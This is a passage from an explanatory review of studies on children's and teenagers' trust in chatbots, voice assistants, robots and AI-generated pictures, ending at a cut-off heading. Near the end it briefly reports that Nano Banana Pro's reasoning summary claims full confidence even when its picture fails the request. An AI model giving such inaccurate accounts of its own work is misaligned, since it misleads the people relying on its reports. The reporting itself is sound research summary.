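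High stakes can lead students to check answers they don't doubt. Some students asked a teacher about anything that might come up in the college entrance exam, however convincing ChatGPT's answer was. But students often first encounter a topic in ordinary homework, where the stakes seem low and time is short. One student said that when an assignment was due the next day, there was no time to check, so they submitted the answer with a few changes. Another put question marks beside unchecked parts but usually forgot to come back to them.

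A third student had a better rule and opened the textbook whenever a concept was unfamiliar. This only requires the student to recognise that the topic is new, not to notice anything wrong with the answer. Even that may be harder with a chatbot available, if students react like the adults in the film-question experiments, who mostly stopped saying "I don't know" once they had an AI answer.

Zhou warns that students may have played down copying and exaggerated their checking. To limit this, the interview questions were about recent, specific pieces of work instead of general attitudes. A more serious problem is that students can only describe errors they noticed, such as the reversed photosynthesis. All 16 students who had initially trusted the chatbot said they became more aware of its limits after running into errors, and one now called it a "knowledgeable parrot that sometimes just makes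 up stories". They may well be more careful now, but interviews can't show how many errors they still miss.

### Whether seeing errors helps

If students become more careful after catching an error, teachers could show them some errors on purpose. In *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this with 26 middle-school girls in two workshops at an American university. The girls marked five screenshots of ChatGPT answers as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs.

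The girls marked these wrong answers as correct 59 percent of the time. Numbered steps and specific dates helped persuade them. The multiplication was 32,874 × 34,918. ChatGPT's answer, according to the paper, was 1,147,010, about a thousand times too small. In one workshop, 67 percent of the girls accepted it. In the other, a few girls began working it out by hand, others saw them and did the same, and 36 percent accepted it.

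The girls became more critical once they learned which answers were wrong. One asked why anyone should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it could not multiply. Solyst and colleagues describe this as a shift from overtrust to disillusionment. However, they inferred the shift from notes on the discussion and did not measure trust before and after. The girls saw only screenshots, and most of the questions had little to do with school science.

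Lower trust is useful only if students reject more wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested this with 36 students in their last year of high school in Estonia. Nineteen, chosen at random, read a text that explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and that included screenshots of hallucinations. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. All 36 then worked through eight mathematics puzzles, each shown with a solution from GPT-4o. Four of the solutions were right and four were wrong.

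| | Read about ChatGPT's limits | Read the general introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong solutions | 49% | 56% |
| Accepted right solutions | 63% | 81% |
| Difference | 14 points | 25 points |

The text made students less likely to accept any solution, right or wrong, and if anything worse at telling the two apart. Only the drop in accepting right solutions was statistically significant. The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a real benefit. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions accepted to a rise of 13.

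Students could have caught some of the errors without an outside source, by comparing the solution with the puzzle. In one puzzle, four girls are aged 3, 8, 12 and 14, in some order. GPT-4o's solution gave one girl's age as 6, and 21 of the 36 students accepted it. Students who spent longer on the wrong solutions tended to accept fewer of them, but those who had read about hallucinations did not spend longer than the others.

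### A lesson with practice

A longer lesson with practice had clearer effects, though on a different problem. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested 116 students, typically aged 13 to 15, at one French middle school, using the same kind of science problems as the study of 63 students. Two days earlier, 76 of the students had attended a two-hour workshop that explained how language models write and why they make mistakes. Working in small groups on other topics, they then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and improving the question if necessary. In the test, most students used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, though some had to switch to other models when access failed.

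| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor suggested question | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good suggested question | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor suggestion | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Students who had attended the workshop also judged ChatGPT's answers more accurately. When students who had not attended replaced a good suggested question with their own, their solutions tended to be worse. This was not true of those who had attended, so they had probably learned something about what makes a question good, and not just to distrust the suggested one.

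The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 students who had attended it but missed the test. If those were weaker students, their absence could explain much of the one-point difference in scores. It is less likely to explain why follow-up questions doubled. Students had the chatbot throughout the test, so the scores do not show what they could explain without it.

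The workshop mainly helped students deal with unhelpful answers. Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach or measure checking facts against outside sources. Students can compare a question with the homework sheet to see that it leaves something out, but the sheet does little to help them spot a false answer. This may partly explain why the workshop changed what students did and the Estonian text did not, although two hours of practice would probably have more effect than four minutes of reading anyway.

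In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025), 109 Greek 16-year-olds spent about eight hours in autumn 2025 learning about and using ChatGPT-5. They asked it questions that Sivenas had picked because ChatGPT-5 answered them incorrectly, for example by inventing scientific facts or getting historical details wrong. The students looked up the right answers, then searched for errors in its answers on topics they chose themselves.

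Sivenas interviewed 36 of them afterwards. Many planned to ask mainly about subjects they already knew something about, so that they could judge the answers. This would protect them from many errors, but it would also stop them from using the chatbot to learn about anything new to them. Seven still expected to learn new things from it without questioning its answers. The study had no comparison group, and Sivenas recorded what students intended to do, not what they did later.

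Twenty-one of those interviewed were worried about accuracy. All had read the notice under the chat box that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but 20 thought it might be about calculations. A student who reads the notice that way has no reason to think of it when asking about photosynthesis.

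## Young children judging answers and pictures from machines

Unlike the teenagers in the science studies, who could open a textbook, children who are only starting to read mostly depend on someone else for answers. They must choose whom to ask and decide whether to believe the reply. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, studied both decisions in 310 American children aged 4 to 6. In the first experiment, 143 children chose between a voice assistant and another child, and in the second, 167 chose between a voice assistant and a teacher.

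### Asking the assistant and accepting its answer

Each child talked to an experimenter over Zoom. The experimenter showed photos of Alexa, Siri and Google Home, which answer spoken questions, and used the one the child knew most about for the rest of the session. For each of five science topics, such as why it rains and how fish breathe under water, the child first said whom they would rather ask. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each source and asked which explanation the child liked.

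One of the two explanations was always circular, meaning it mostly repeated the question as a statement. The other was noncircular and gave a cause. For example, the circular explanation about fish was that they breathe under the water and don't live on land, while the noncircular one was that they take in water through their gills and get oxygen from it into their blood. For about half of the children, the assistant gave all the noncircular explanations, and for the rest, the human did.

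Most children in both experiments wanted to ask the assistant before they had heard any explanation, and they continued to prefer it across the five topics. Most also accepted the assistant's explanations over the other child's and the teacher's. Haber and colleagues report significance tests for these preferences but no percentages, so it is hard to tell how strong the preferences were. In an earlier study they cite, about 30 children aged 5 and 6 were more likely to ask a voice assistant than a person about obscure animals, but had no clear preference about whose information to accept.

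Haber and colleagues suggest that children consider the quality of an explanation when a person gives it but often ignore quality when an assistant does. Part of their evidence comes from grouping the children by whose explanations they mostly accepted. In the first experiment, children who mostly accepted the other child's explanations had more often heard that child give the noncircular ones (p = 0.02). Among children who mostly accepted the assistant's explanations, quality made no significant difference (p = 0.12).

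This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a child who stops siding with the assistant has to side with the human instead. Suppose there are 70 children in each condition. If 55 side with the assistant when its explanations are better and 40 when they are worse, then 15 and 30 side with the human. The difference is 15 children in both groups, but the p-value is about 0.12 among the 95 who sided with the assistant and about 0.03 among the 45 who sided with the human, only because the second group is smaller. The counts are invented, but the p-values are very close to the real ones. In the second experiment, quality made a significant difference in both groups.

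The children's ratings are better evidence. At the end, the experimenter asked whether each source had been very good or not very good at explaining. Children tended to rate the assistant as good even if all its explanations had been circular, but they split evenly on a teacher who had given circular explanations. When asked who was better at answering science questions, children chose the assistant over the teacher if the assistant had given the noncircular explanations, but split evenly if the teacher had given them.

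Children had trouble explaining their choices. When the experimenter asked why they liked an explanation, between 31 and 39 percent mostly answered "I don't know." One child who rated the assistant higher said, "She's more smarter than five billion teachers." Children often said they wanted to ask a source because it was knowledgeable, but only about one in ten mainly gave that reason for liking what the source said.

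The set-up probably favoured the assistant. Children chose the device they knew best, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. The experimenter also introduced the devices at the start, which may have suggested that the study was about the devices. Children may also like an explanation without believing it. Some of the circular explanations were better than others. One was that planes fly because they go fast enough to stay in the air, and speed is part of how wings produce lift.

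None of the circular explanations contained a planted error, so the experiments don't show whether a 5-year-old would accept a false explanation from Alexa. The explanations were more like the vague answers about fossils that ChatGPT gave the French teenagers, which taught them nothing new but didn't misinform them. No device spoke during the experiments either, so they measure children's opinions of assistants more than their reactions to one.

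### Checking less after hearing only true statements

Young children can check claims carefully when they have just heard something they know is wrong. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024) showed this in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, a study of 60 children aged 4 to 6 recruited in parks around San Francisco.

The children went through an e-book about animals on a touchscreen. For each of 12 statements, they looked at a picture, heard a recording and said whether the statement was right or wrong. Half of the children heard only true statements, while the other half heard four that were plainly false, such as that zebras have red and green stripes. The pictures were always accurate, so a child who knew nothing about zebras could still see the mistake.

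The next chapter was about aliens called zorpies. It claimed that all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses, and it showed 20 of them in dark sunglasses. Children could tap a zorpie to take its glasses off. After each tap, they could accept the claim, reject it or check another zorpie. Every zorpie had three eyes, so each check supported the claim.

Children who had heard some false animal facts checked an average of 6.63 zorpies, compared with 2.17 for children who had heard only true ones. Some children in the first group checked all or nearly all of the 20, which raised the average, but the difference remained when the researchers capped each child's count at eight.

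Extra checks matter if the claim is false. Suppose that two of the 20 zorpies did not have three eyes. The chance that a child who checks *n* of them misses both is

(20 − *n*)(19 − *n*) ÷ (20 × 19).

A child who checks two would find an exception about 19 percent of the time, and a child who checks seven, about 59 percent. In simulations using the children's actual numbers of checks, Orticio and colleagues also found that those who had heard false statements would have discovered a false claim more often.

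The false statements made children check more, but all but three of the 60 still accepted the claim in the end. This is a better result than that of the Estonian students in the previous section, who rejected more of ChatGPT's correct solutions after reading about its failures. One likely reason is that the children could check with one tap and get a clear answer, while the Estonian students had to work through a puzzle. The children had also just caught some errors themselves, rather than reading that errors happen.

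In a second experiment, Orticio and colleagues presented the statements to 62 children aged 4 to 7 as search results, each with a different voice and style of picture. The share of false statements ranged from zero to 80 percent. The more false statements children heard, the more zorpies they checked, though the exact shape of this relationship is uncertain because there were only 12 or 13 children at each level. The effect was stronger in older children, especially the 7-year-olds. The first experiment, which had no 7-year-olds, found no such difference with age.

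Checking less is reasonable when everything so far has been true, but children can only count the errors they notice. Orticio and colleagues used blatant errors, and they expect that errors children can't detect would probably not make them check more. If a chatbot is right 95 times out of 100 and a child misses the other five, it will seem as accurate to that child as the all-true e-book. An adult who knows the subject would notice some of the five and become more careful, but the child would trust the chatbot more. The child would then miss even more errors than the calculation for the statistics tutor suggests, because that calculation assumes the rate of catching errors stays fixed.

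The children also applied what they had learned about animal facts to aliens. Similarly, a 7-year-old who has asked a chatbot dozens of questions about sharks and never noticed a mistake may assume that it is just as accurate about the Vikings.

Orticio and colleagues argue that adults who try to show children only accurate information may make them too trusting, and that children might benefit from meeting some errors they can detect. This does not seem to be a good reason to tolerate errors in a chatbot for children, because most of them would be hard to spot and would mislead children without teaching them to check. A parent or teacher could instead make a game of telling children a few obviously false statements. It is unknown whether this would make children more careful with a chatbot. The experiments don't show whether the children had become suspicious of the e-book, the touchscreen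 or the experimenter, and the alien test came straight after the animal facts. Evidence from adults is mixed. One study found that blatant misinformation made people less susceptible to subtler misinformation, but later attempts to replicate it failed.

Children also need a way to check what they are told. The zorpies were all on one screen, and children could settle the question by taking off the zorpies' glasses. A child who doubts what a chatbot says about gills has no check that simple. Orticio and colleagues think teaching children where to find evidence may be more useful than making them more sceptical.

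### Telling a machine's work from a person's

Children can trust some sources more than others only if they know which source they are dealing with, and they often don't know this for text and pictures online. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a Temple University study, tested whether 37 children aged 6 to 10 could tell a person's work from a machine's.

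The researchers told the children that a teacher called Ms. Shelby and a "SmartBot" could both supply stories and pictures. The children watched the SmartBot write a story about space and make a picture of a golden retriever. They then sorted 128 items, knowing that exactly half were Ms. Shelby's. Forty-nine adults aged 18 to 34 did the same task.

Adults were right 59 percent of the time and children 49 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin. The children's results varied by type of item:

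| Items | Made by people | Made by a machine | Children's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Photos from before 2017 | Gemini 1.0 | 54% |
| Art | Works by known artists | Gemini 1.0 | 51% |
| Texts | Children's non-fiction books | ChatGPT (version 4.0) | 47% |
| Faces | Photos | StyleGAN2, an older face generator | 43% |

The children did significantly better than chance on objects and significantly worse than chance on texts and faces. Langer and colleagues attribute the poor results to a bias towards seeing things as human-made, but a bias alone would not push accuracy below half. There were 32 faces, 16 of them real, so a child who called every face human would get 16 right. To do worse than that, children had to call the generated faces human more often than the real ones. The generated faces may have been closer to what children expect a face to look like.

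Children who were older, had larger vocabularies or scored higher on a reasoning test did no better than the others. Children whose parents reported more use of technology at home did worse (a correlation of −0.52). These children may see so much generated material that it looks normal to them, or they may be used to newer models and expect a machine's pictures to be more polished than the ones in the test. The measure of technology use covered everything from televisions to robot vacuum cleaners, so it doesn't show which kind of use matters, if any does.

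The sample was small and well off. About half of the families earned more than $125,000 a year, and nearly all the others who reported an income earned at least $75,000. The models were also already old when the study came out in March 2026. Some children looked for blurry backgrounds, which newer image models have largely fixed. With pictures from current models, adults would probably lose some of their advantage over the children, whose scores had little room to fall.

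A child who correctly sorted every item by whether a person or AI made it would still not know which ones were true. ChatGPT's passage about the moon may have been accurate, and a person can write something false or outdated, such as an old count of Saturn's moons. For the same reason, labeling a text or picture as AI-made would not show a child whether to believe it.

Some children may confuse whether something is true with whether a person made it. Asked to explain a judgement about one of the human-made items, one child said, "Because it is true." If the child meant that true things come from people, the child would attribute a generated passage that sounds true to Ms. Shelby, and might attribute an odd but accurate passage from a book to the SmartBot. However, children's explanations least often mentioned whether the content made sense, and more often mentioned details of the particular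 item or how real it looked.

A separate question came closer to measuring overtrust. Eight of the 37 children thought the SmartBot always gave correct information. Most did not, even though they had only seen it write a story and make a picture. About half thought it could think for itself, and all but two knew it was not alive.

### When a robot gets things wrong

Robots are useful for studying how trust changes with age because researchers can choose when a robot makes mistakes. In a typical experiment, a robot or a person names familiar objects, sometimes wrongly, and then names unfamiliar ones. If children adopt the new names, researchers take this as a sign of trust.

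Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore. At every age, children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate person. Younger children trusted an inaccurate robot less than an inaccurate person, while older children treated the two alike. Huang (2023), in *Preschoolers and competent robot*, summarises a study in which children could learn from a competent robot or an incompetent person. Five-year-olds preferred the robot, while 3-year-olds had no preference. The results were similar whether the robot looked like a person or a truck.

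These two results fit together if 3-year-olds give people some credit just for being people, and 5-year-olds care more about who gets things right. In a third study, Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a person side by side. When only one of them had been right before, children favoured that one. When both had been right, they leaned towards the robot. But younger children leaned more towards the robot and older ones increasingly preferred the person, according to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*. It is therefore unsettled how preschoolers' preference between robots and people changes with age. The studies agree that an obvious error can make preschoolers trust a robot less, as it can with a person.

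Children may still be kinder to the machine when judging intent. In the study by Stower and colleagues, they tended to think the person's mistakes were deliberate, but they did not think this of the robot's.

Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, tracked how trust changed from one answer to the next. In their study, 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults played a word game with a partner, either a robot or a woman, shown in recorded videos. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, and the player then chose a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After each round, the game showed whether the player and the partner had been right.

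The game had six versions. The partner was either a human or a robot, and after making an error it admitted the mistake, admitted it and apologised, or boasted of having given the wrong answer. The table gives the range across all six.

| Partner's errors so far | Children who followed the partner | Adults who followed the partner |
|---|---|---|
| One | 57–68% | 75–96% |
| Two | 7–43% | 39–64% |
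| Three | 11–25% | 32–46% |

Someone choosing at random would pick the partner's word a third of the time. Most children and adults therefore kept trusting the partner after one error and changed their minds only after a second. Players followed the partner less often in the inaccurate rounds than in the accurate ones, by 45 percentage points among 6- and 7-year-olds and 33 among adults. The 4- and 5-year-olds did not differ clearly from either group. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that schoolchildren took the game more seriously as a test of learning, while adults have learned from experience that a few wrong answers don't make a source useless. Adults also played without an experimenter present, so they may have paid less attention.

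The 6- and 7-year-olds were more forgiving of a robot that apologised than of a person who did. Flanagan and colleagues think that children of this age may see a person's apology as just good manners and a robot's as sincere. But the robot made another error after each apology, so the children who stayed with it were wrong to do so. Chatbots also apologise readily, as Waddington found, and their apologies are little evidence that the next answer will be better.

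### One mistake may not be enough

An older experiment with science questions gives reason to doubt that children will soon abandon a chatbot that makes mistakes, although the robot experiments might suggest they will. Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues (2020), in *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, tested 57 Spanish pupils aged about 7, 57 aged about 10, and 57 university students. Each got a booklet of questions with two answers to choose from. One answer came with a photo of their own science teacher, and the other with a picture of a computer showing Google's homepage.

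The first two questions, such as how many eyes a jellyfish has, were too hard for most participants. The third was an easy question about the sound a dog makes, and one of the sources answered it with a nonsense word. Nearly everyone spotted this error. The researchers then asked two more hard questions to see whether participants now avoided the source that had been wrong.

Participants did not choose a source less often after it gave a wrong answer. The 7-year-olds and the adults chose each source about as often as before, while the 10-year-olds chose the source that had been wrong more often, whether it was the teacher or the Internet. Guerrero and colleagues find this hard to explain. They suggest that some participants took the error as a joke, or looked only at the answers and ignored where they came from. The 10-year-olds' result could also be due to chance, since there were only two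 questions after the error.

The word game gives a simpler explanation for why trust did not drop, because most of its players also stayed with their partner after a single error. A chatbot usually gives many correct answers between mistakes, so a child may use it for months without catching two errors in a row.

### From search engines to chatbots

Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would give better answers about past, present and future events. Children of all these ages preferred Google for the past. For current events, trust in Google rose with age. The children were more doubtful that either could predict the future, but they still preferred Google.

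Many children explained that Google has access to a wide range of information. That is a good reason to use a search engine, which links to pages other people wrote, but a weaker reason to believe a language model, which can produce a false sentence even if the right page was in its training text. A child who sees an AI summary above the search results may not realise that the two work differently.

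Chatbots did worse than Google in a student project at the University of Michigan. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a grown-up over a chatbot in 60 percent of responses, and a doctor over a chatbot in 98 percent. They recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate, but thought that it can't experience things or empathise. Those abilities matter less for history homework than for health, so the children might well have preferred the chatbot for homework.

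It would be easy to conclude from these studies that children trust machines less as they grow up. But the studies also differ in the person whom children could choose instead:

| Study | Age | Machine | Person | Whom children preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haber and colleagues | 4–6 | Voice assistant | Another child | The assistant |
| Haber and colleagues | 4–6 | Voice assistant | A teacher in a picture | The assistant |
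| Guerrero and colleagues | 7 | Internet | Their own science teacher | Neither |
| Guerrero and colleagues | 10 | Internet | Their own science teacher | The teacher |
| Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch | 7–10 | Google | A person | Google, for past events |
| Murugavel and Girouard | 7–14 | Chatbot | A grown-up | The grown-up, slightly |
| Murugavel and Girouard | 7–14 | Chatbot | A doctor | The doctor, nearly always |

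Children favored machines most when the alternative was a person with no particular expertise, and least when it was an expert or a teacher they knew. The exception was the teacher in the experiments with 4- to 6-year-olds, who was shown only as a picture. Age may matter less than it seems, and a child's own teacher may have more influence than the voice-assistant experiments suggest.

There is much less evidence on whether older children are better at noticing a chatbot's errors. *Age Related Differences in Children's Recognition of Errors made by AI Chatbots* (Bakhtiari and Girouard) describes an unfinished student project at the same university. Children aged 7 to 14 see two statements from a pair of chatbots, doctors or other adults, and say which one contains an error. With 149 of a planned 288 responses collected, younger children found the error less often. No published version seems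 to exist. The abstract describes the errors as grammatical, and a child can spot bad grammar without knowing anything about the subject. Sneller and Girouard-Hallam (2025) planned a more relevant study, in which 216 children of the same ages would judge the reliability of a human's or a chatbot's answers to health-science questions. They had not begun collecting data when they announced it.

From about age 8, children consider how confident two people seem when their accounts conflict, according to PsyPost's *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*. This skill could help them judge answers, but the study involved human witnesses, and with a chatbot the same skill could mislead them. If a parent says "I think it was about 1700, but let me look it up" and the chatbot gives a precise date without hesitating, an 8-year-old who has just learned to weigh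 confidence may believe the chatbot.

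## AI-made pictures and accounts of Neanderthal life

Some of a chatbot's errors are things that scholars once believed, so a novice who checks an answer against an old book may find the same mistake there. Neanderthals, close relatives of modern humans who died out about 40,000 years ago, are a good subject for studying such errors because ideas about them have changed a great deal. The first descriptions of their bones, in the 1860s, likened parts of the skull to a chimpanzee's. Museum dioramas of the early twentieth century still showed hunched figures in simple clothing. Since the 1950s, many archaeologists have argued that Neanderthals were much more capable than these portrayals suggest, though how capable is still in dispute.

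*Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past* (Magnani and Clindaniel, 2025) compared 200 AI-generated texts and 400 AI-generated pictures of Neanderthal life with a century of scholarship. GPT-3.5, the old model that the French teenagers used, wrote the texts, and DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model from 2023, made the pictures. For half of the texts, the researchers asked only for a paragraph about a day in the life of a Neanderthal. For the other half, they also told the model that it was an expert on Neanderthal behaviour. They asked for the pictures in much the same two ways.

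DALL-E 3 normally rewrites a request before drawing. One rewrite of the plain request added caves, boulders and rough clothing, and one of the expert request added woolly mammoths and a heavy brow ridge. For half of the pictures, the researchers therefore added an instruction to use the request as written.

For their sample of the scholarship, the researchers took 2,063 abstracts, dated from 1923 to 2023, from the digital library JSTOR. Full articles would have contained more information, but the researchers could get only 378. Most of those were from 1927 or earlier, apparently because their American copyright had expired.

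### Turning texts and pictures into dates

Magnani and Clindaniel compared pictures with abstracts using CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and their captions. CLIP converts any text or picture into a list of 512 numbers, which give a position in a space with 512 dimensions, just as two numbers give a position on a map. Training adjusts CLIP to place each picture close to its own caption and further from other captions, so a photo of a dog should be near the words "a photo of a dog".

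The researchers then measured how far each AI output was from the abstracts. They used the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in *a* and *b* and adding the results, and |*a*| is the distance of point *a* from zero. If each point had two numbers instead of 512, the points (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine distance of 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. The directions from zero to (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles, so the cosine distance between those points is 1.

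The researchers gave the outputs an "age" by calculating their average distance from each year's abstracts and averaging the 20 closest years. If those years ran from 1980 to 1999, the age would be 1989.5.

By this measure, the texts were closest to scholarship of the early 1960s, DALL-E 3's rewritten requests to that of the early 1970s, and the pictures to that of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

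Magnani and Clindaniel also used software to sort the abstracts into clusters by subject. On average, every kind of AI output fell into one broad cluster about Neanderthal behaviour, which they then divided into four smaller ones on ancient DNA, population and diet, toolmaking, and behaviour inferred from fossils. The software leaves out any item that is too far from the dense part of every cluster. It left out about 4 percent of the abstracts and 17 percent of the pictures, but 82 percent of the plain texts and 51 percent of the expert ones. Nearly all the remaining texts were in the toolmaking cluster.

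### Old bodies and new tools

Magnani and Clindaniel also looked closely at the most typical picture from each of the four sets. The figures were slightly stooped and very hairy, with jaws that jutted too far, brow ridges that were too heavy and skulls that were too low for any real Neanderthal. The researchers compare these outdated bodies to drawings from the early twentieth century. The pictures from rewritten expert requests were less wrong, with less hair and more human faces.

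The technology, by contrast, was too advanced. Some pictures showed baskets, ladders and thatched roofs, and even glass vessels and metal tools, which people first made tens of thousands of years after the Neanderthals died out. All four typical pictures had muscular men in the foreground. The only child, shown playing, was in a picture made from an expert request.

The texts had fewer obvious faults but made Neanderthal life too simple. The typical ones mentioned only stone, hide and wood as materials, although Neanderthals also used bone and plant fibres. They described keeping a fire going but not lighting one, which may not be a mistake, since archaeologists have argued over whether Neanderthals could make fire. The plain text was mostly about caves and hunting, while the expert text added plant foods, open-air shelters and caring for the young. Another expert text described men hunting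 and women and older children gathering plants, without mentioning how little direct evidence there is of who did what.

A 10-year-old might well notice a glass jar. But noticing that a brow ridge is too heavy takes some knowledge of the skulls.

### How much the dates show

The pictures were assigned more recent dates than the texts, yet they showed the hairy bodies and the glass vessels. A picture can therefore be close to recent abstracts in CLIP's space and still be inaccurate. CLIP mostly represents what a text or picture is about, so abstracts arguing for and against the claim that Neanderthals buried their dead would probably be close together.

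*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this kind of distance matches expert opinion. Five experts rated 250 pictures that a newer OpenAI model had drawn in answer to exam questions. A score based on CLIP correlated only weakly with the experts' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.16). Scores from a checklist that GPT-5 filled in for each picture correlated much more strongly (0.82).

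The clusters may reflect style as much as knowledge. Abstracts report findings, while GPT-3.5's texts tell a story that begins at dawn and ends around the fire. A fully up-to-date story written for children by an archaeologist might also fall outside the clusters, but Magnani and Clindaniel included no stories by people. Asking for expertise may have changed the style more than the facts. The typical expert text explains what a day "would involve" and sounds much more like an abstract than the plain text, in which a Neanderthal wakes up in a cosy cave. The standard version of CLIP also processes only about the first 55 words of a text, so unless the researchers split the texts up, much of each one had no effect.

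The averaging also causes problems. Even a text that matched the latest research perfectly could not be dated to 2023, because the average of 2004 to 2023 is 2013.5. If the years were in random order, the date would be around 1973 to 1983, depending on which years had no abstracts. The date of the rewritten requests is therefore about what chance would give, while the pictures look somewhat newer and the texts older.

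Averaging the closest years can also give a date in a decade that the outputs don't resemble. If ten of the 20 closest years were 1923 to 1932 and the other ten were 2000 to 2009, the date would be 1966. About 20 of the 101 years had no abstracts, so others probably had only one or two. The average distance for a year with so few abstracts varies more, so it is more likely to be among the very closest. If most of the years with one or two abstracts are early, as seems likely, this makes the outputs look older than they should.

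Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that the results are old-fashioned because models have restricted access to newer scholarship. Many recent articles are behind paywalls, so models may learn more from older texts and from public websites that repeat older ideas. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the companies keep their training data secret. It also doesn't explain why the texts reflected ideas decades older than those in the pictures.

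A simpler explanation for the pictures is that image models draw on earlier depictions, which also explains the horns on Viking helmets. *GenAI images of Roman Britain as tools of reception* (2026) points out that only remains and later reconstructions of the ancient world survive, and that these inevitably shape what an image model produces. A century of dioramas, cartoons and films could be enough to produce stooped, hairy men even if every journal article were free to read.

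### What newer image models get right

DALL-E 3 is now well behind the best image models, most visibly in labelled diagrams. For *CAGE*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 requests for school diagrams in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics, such as the human digestive system with nine named organs. DALL-E 3 spelled 64 percent of the labels correctly, and the newer GPT-4o image generator 74 percent. The best of three open models, which anyone can download, spelled only 19 percent correctly. Typical errors were "Mitohcondra" and "Stomaata".

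When GPT-4o instead wrote a program that drew the diagram, 97 percent of the labels counted as correct, because ordinary software prints the letters. But the test checked only whether each word appeared somewhere in the picture, so a diagram that labeled the stomach "liver" would have passed. The diagrams also looked dull, and people with experience in educational publishing or design rated their appearance about 2 out of 5, compared with about 4 for the pictures from image models.

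Wang and colleagues gave image models a harder test of 1,000 drawing questions in ten subjects, based on college-level material. GPT-5 marked each picture against a checklist of requirements, such as that a molecule have exactly eight carbon atoms. A picture passed only if it met every requirement and was readable, consistent and nearly free of spelling mistakes.

| Model | Biology | History | All ten subjects |
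|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 75.6% | 97.6% | 70.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 56.4% | 51.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 22.8% | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 3.8% | 0% | 2.4% |

Although all four models date from 2025, their history percentages match 40, 21, 1 and 0 correct pictures out of 41, so a pupil's results depend heavily on which model an app uses. The test was small, and its requests were about 75 words long and specified many details, whereas a pupil who asks for "a Neanderthal family" leaves almost all the details to the model.

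*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) comes closer to measuring what a model adds on its own. Experts wrote requests based on 1,300 illustrations from scientific journals, and a language model compared the pictures generated from these requests with the originals. GPT Image 2, OpenAI's newer model, scored 0.66 out of 1 for including what was requested and only 0.33 for including useful details found in the original but not the request. About 30 percent of what it drew had no basis in the request or the original.

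Some of those additions may have been correct, since there is more than one good way to illustrate a process. The scoring also counted a label as missing if the model used a correctly spelled synonym. This may be why the models did badly on labels in this test, while Wang and colleagues found nearly perfect spelling in the two best models. Journal illustrations are also harder to make than anything a school needs. Still, the results suggest that even the best models follow instructions much better than they fill in what the instructions leave out, which matters for novices because they write the shortest instructions.

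Better spelling may make the remaining errors harder to notice. A child who sees "Mitohcondra" has some reason to doubt the rest of the diagram. According to *SciIR* (2026), the open model Qwen-Image-2512 drew a cross-section of a cell with no nucleus, and molecules with impossible chemical bonds. A pupil just learning the parts of a cell won't notice that one is missing, and neat labels on the others would make the diagram look more reliable.

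Researchers have checked AI-made historical pictures for objects that don't belong in the period. In *Synthetic History* (2025), a language model lists things that might wrongly appear in a scene, and other software checks each picture for them. These checks found headphones in pictures of the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s. Researchers at Malmö University asked the image model Stable Diffusion for Scandinavia in 1936 and got black-and-white scenes of people in period clothing with mobile phones. The list method finds only what is on the list, so it would probably work better for metal tools in a Neanderthal camp than for a skull of the wrong shape.

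Asking an AI system to check the picture is of limited help. Nano Banana Pro summarises its reasoning and compares the finished picture with the request. *Banana100* (2026) reports that this summary usually expresses full confidence in the picture, even when it completely fails to match the request. A different model may not do much better. In *AnachroBench* (2026), a test of models that interpret pictures, the main difficulty was working out whether an object belonged in the period, rather than recognising it.

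### The opposite fault

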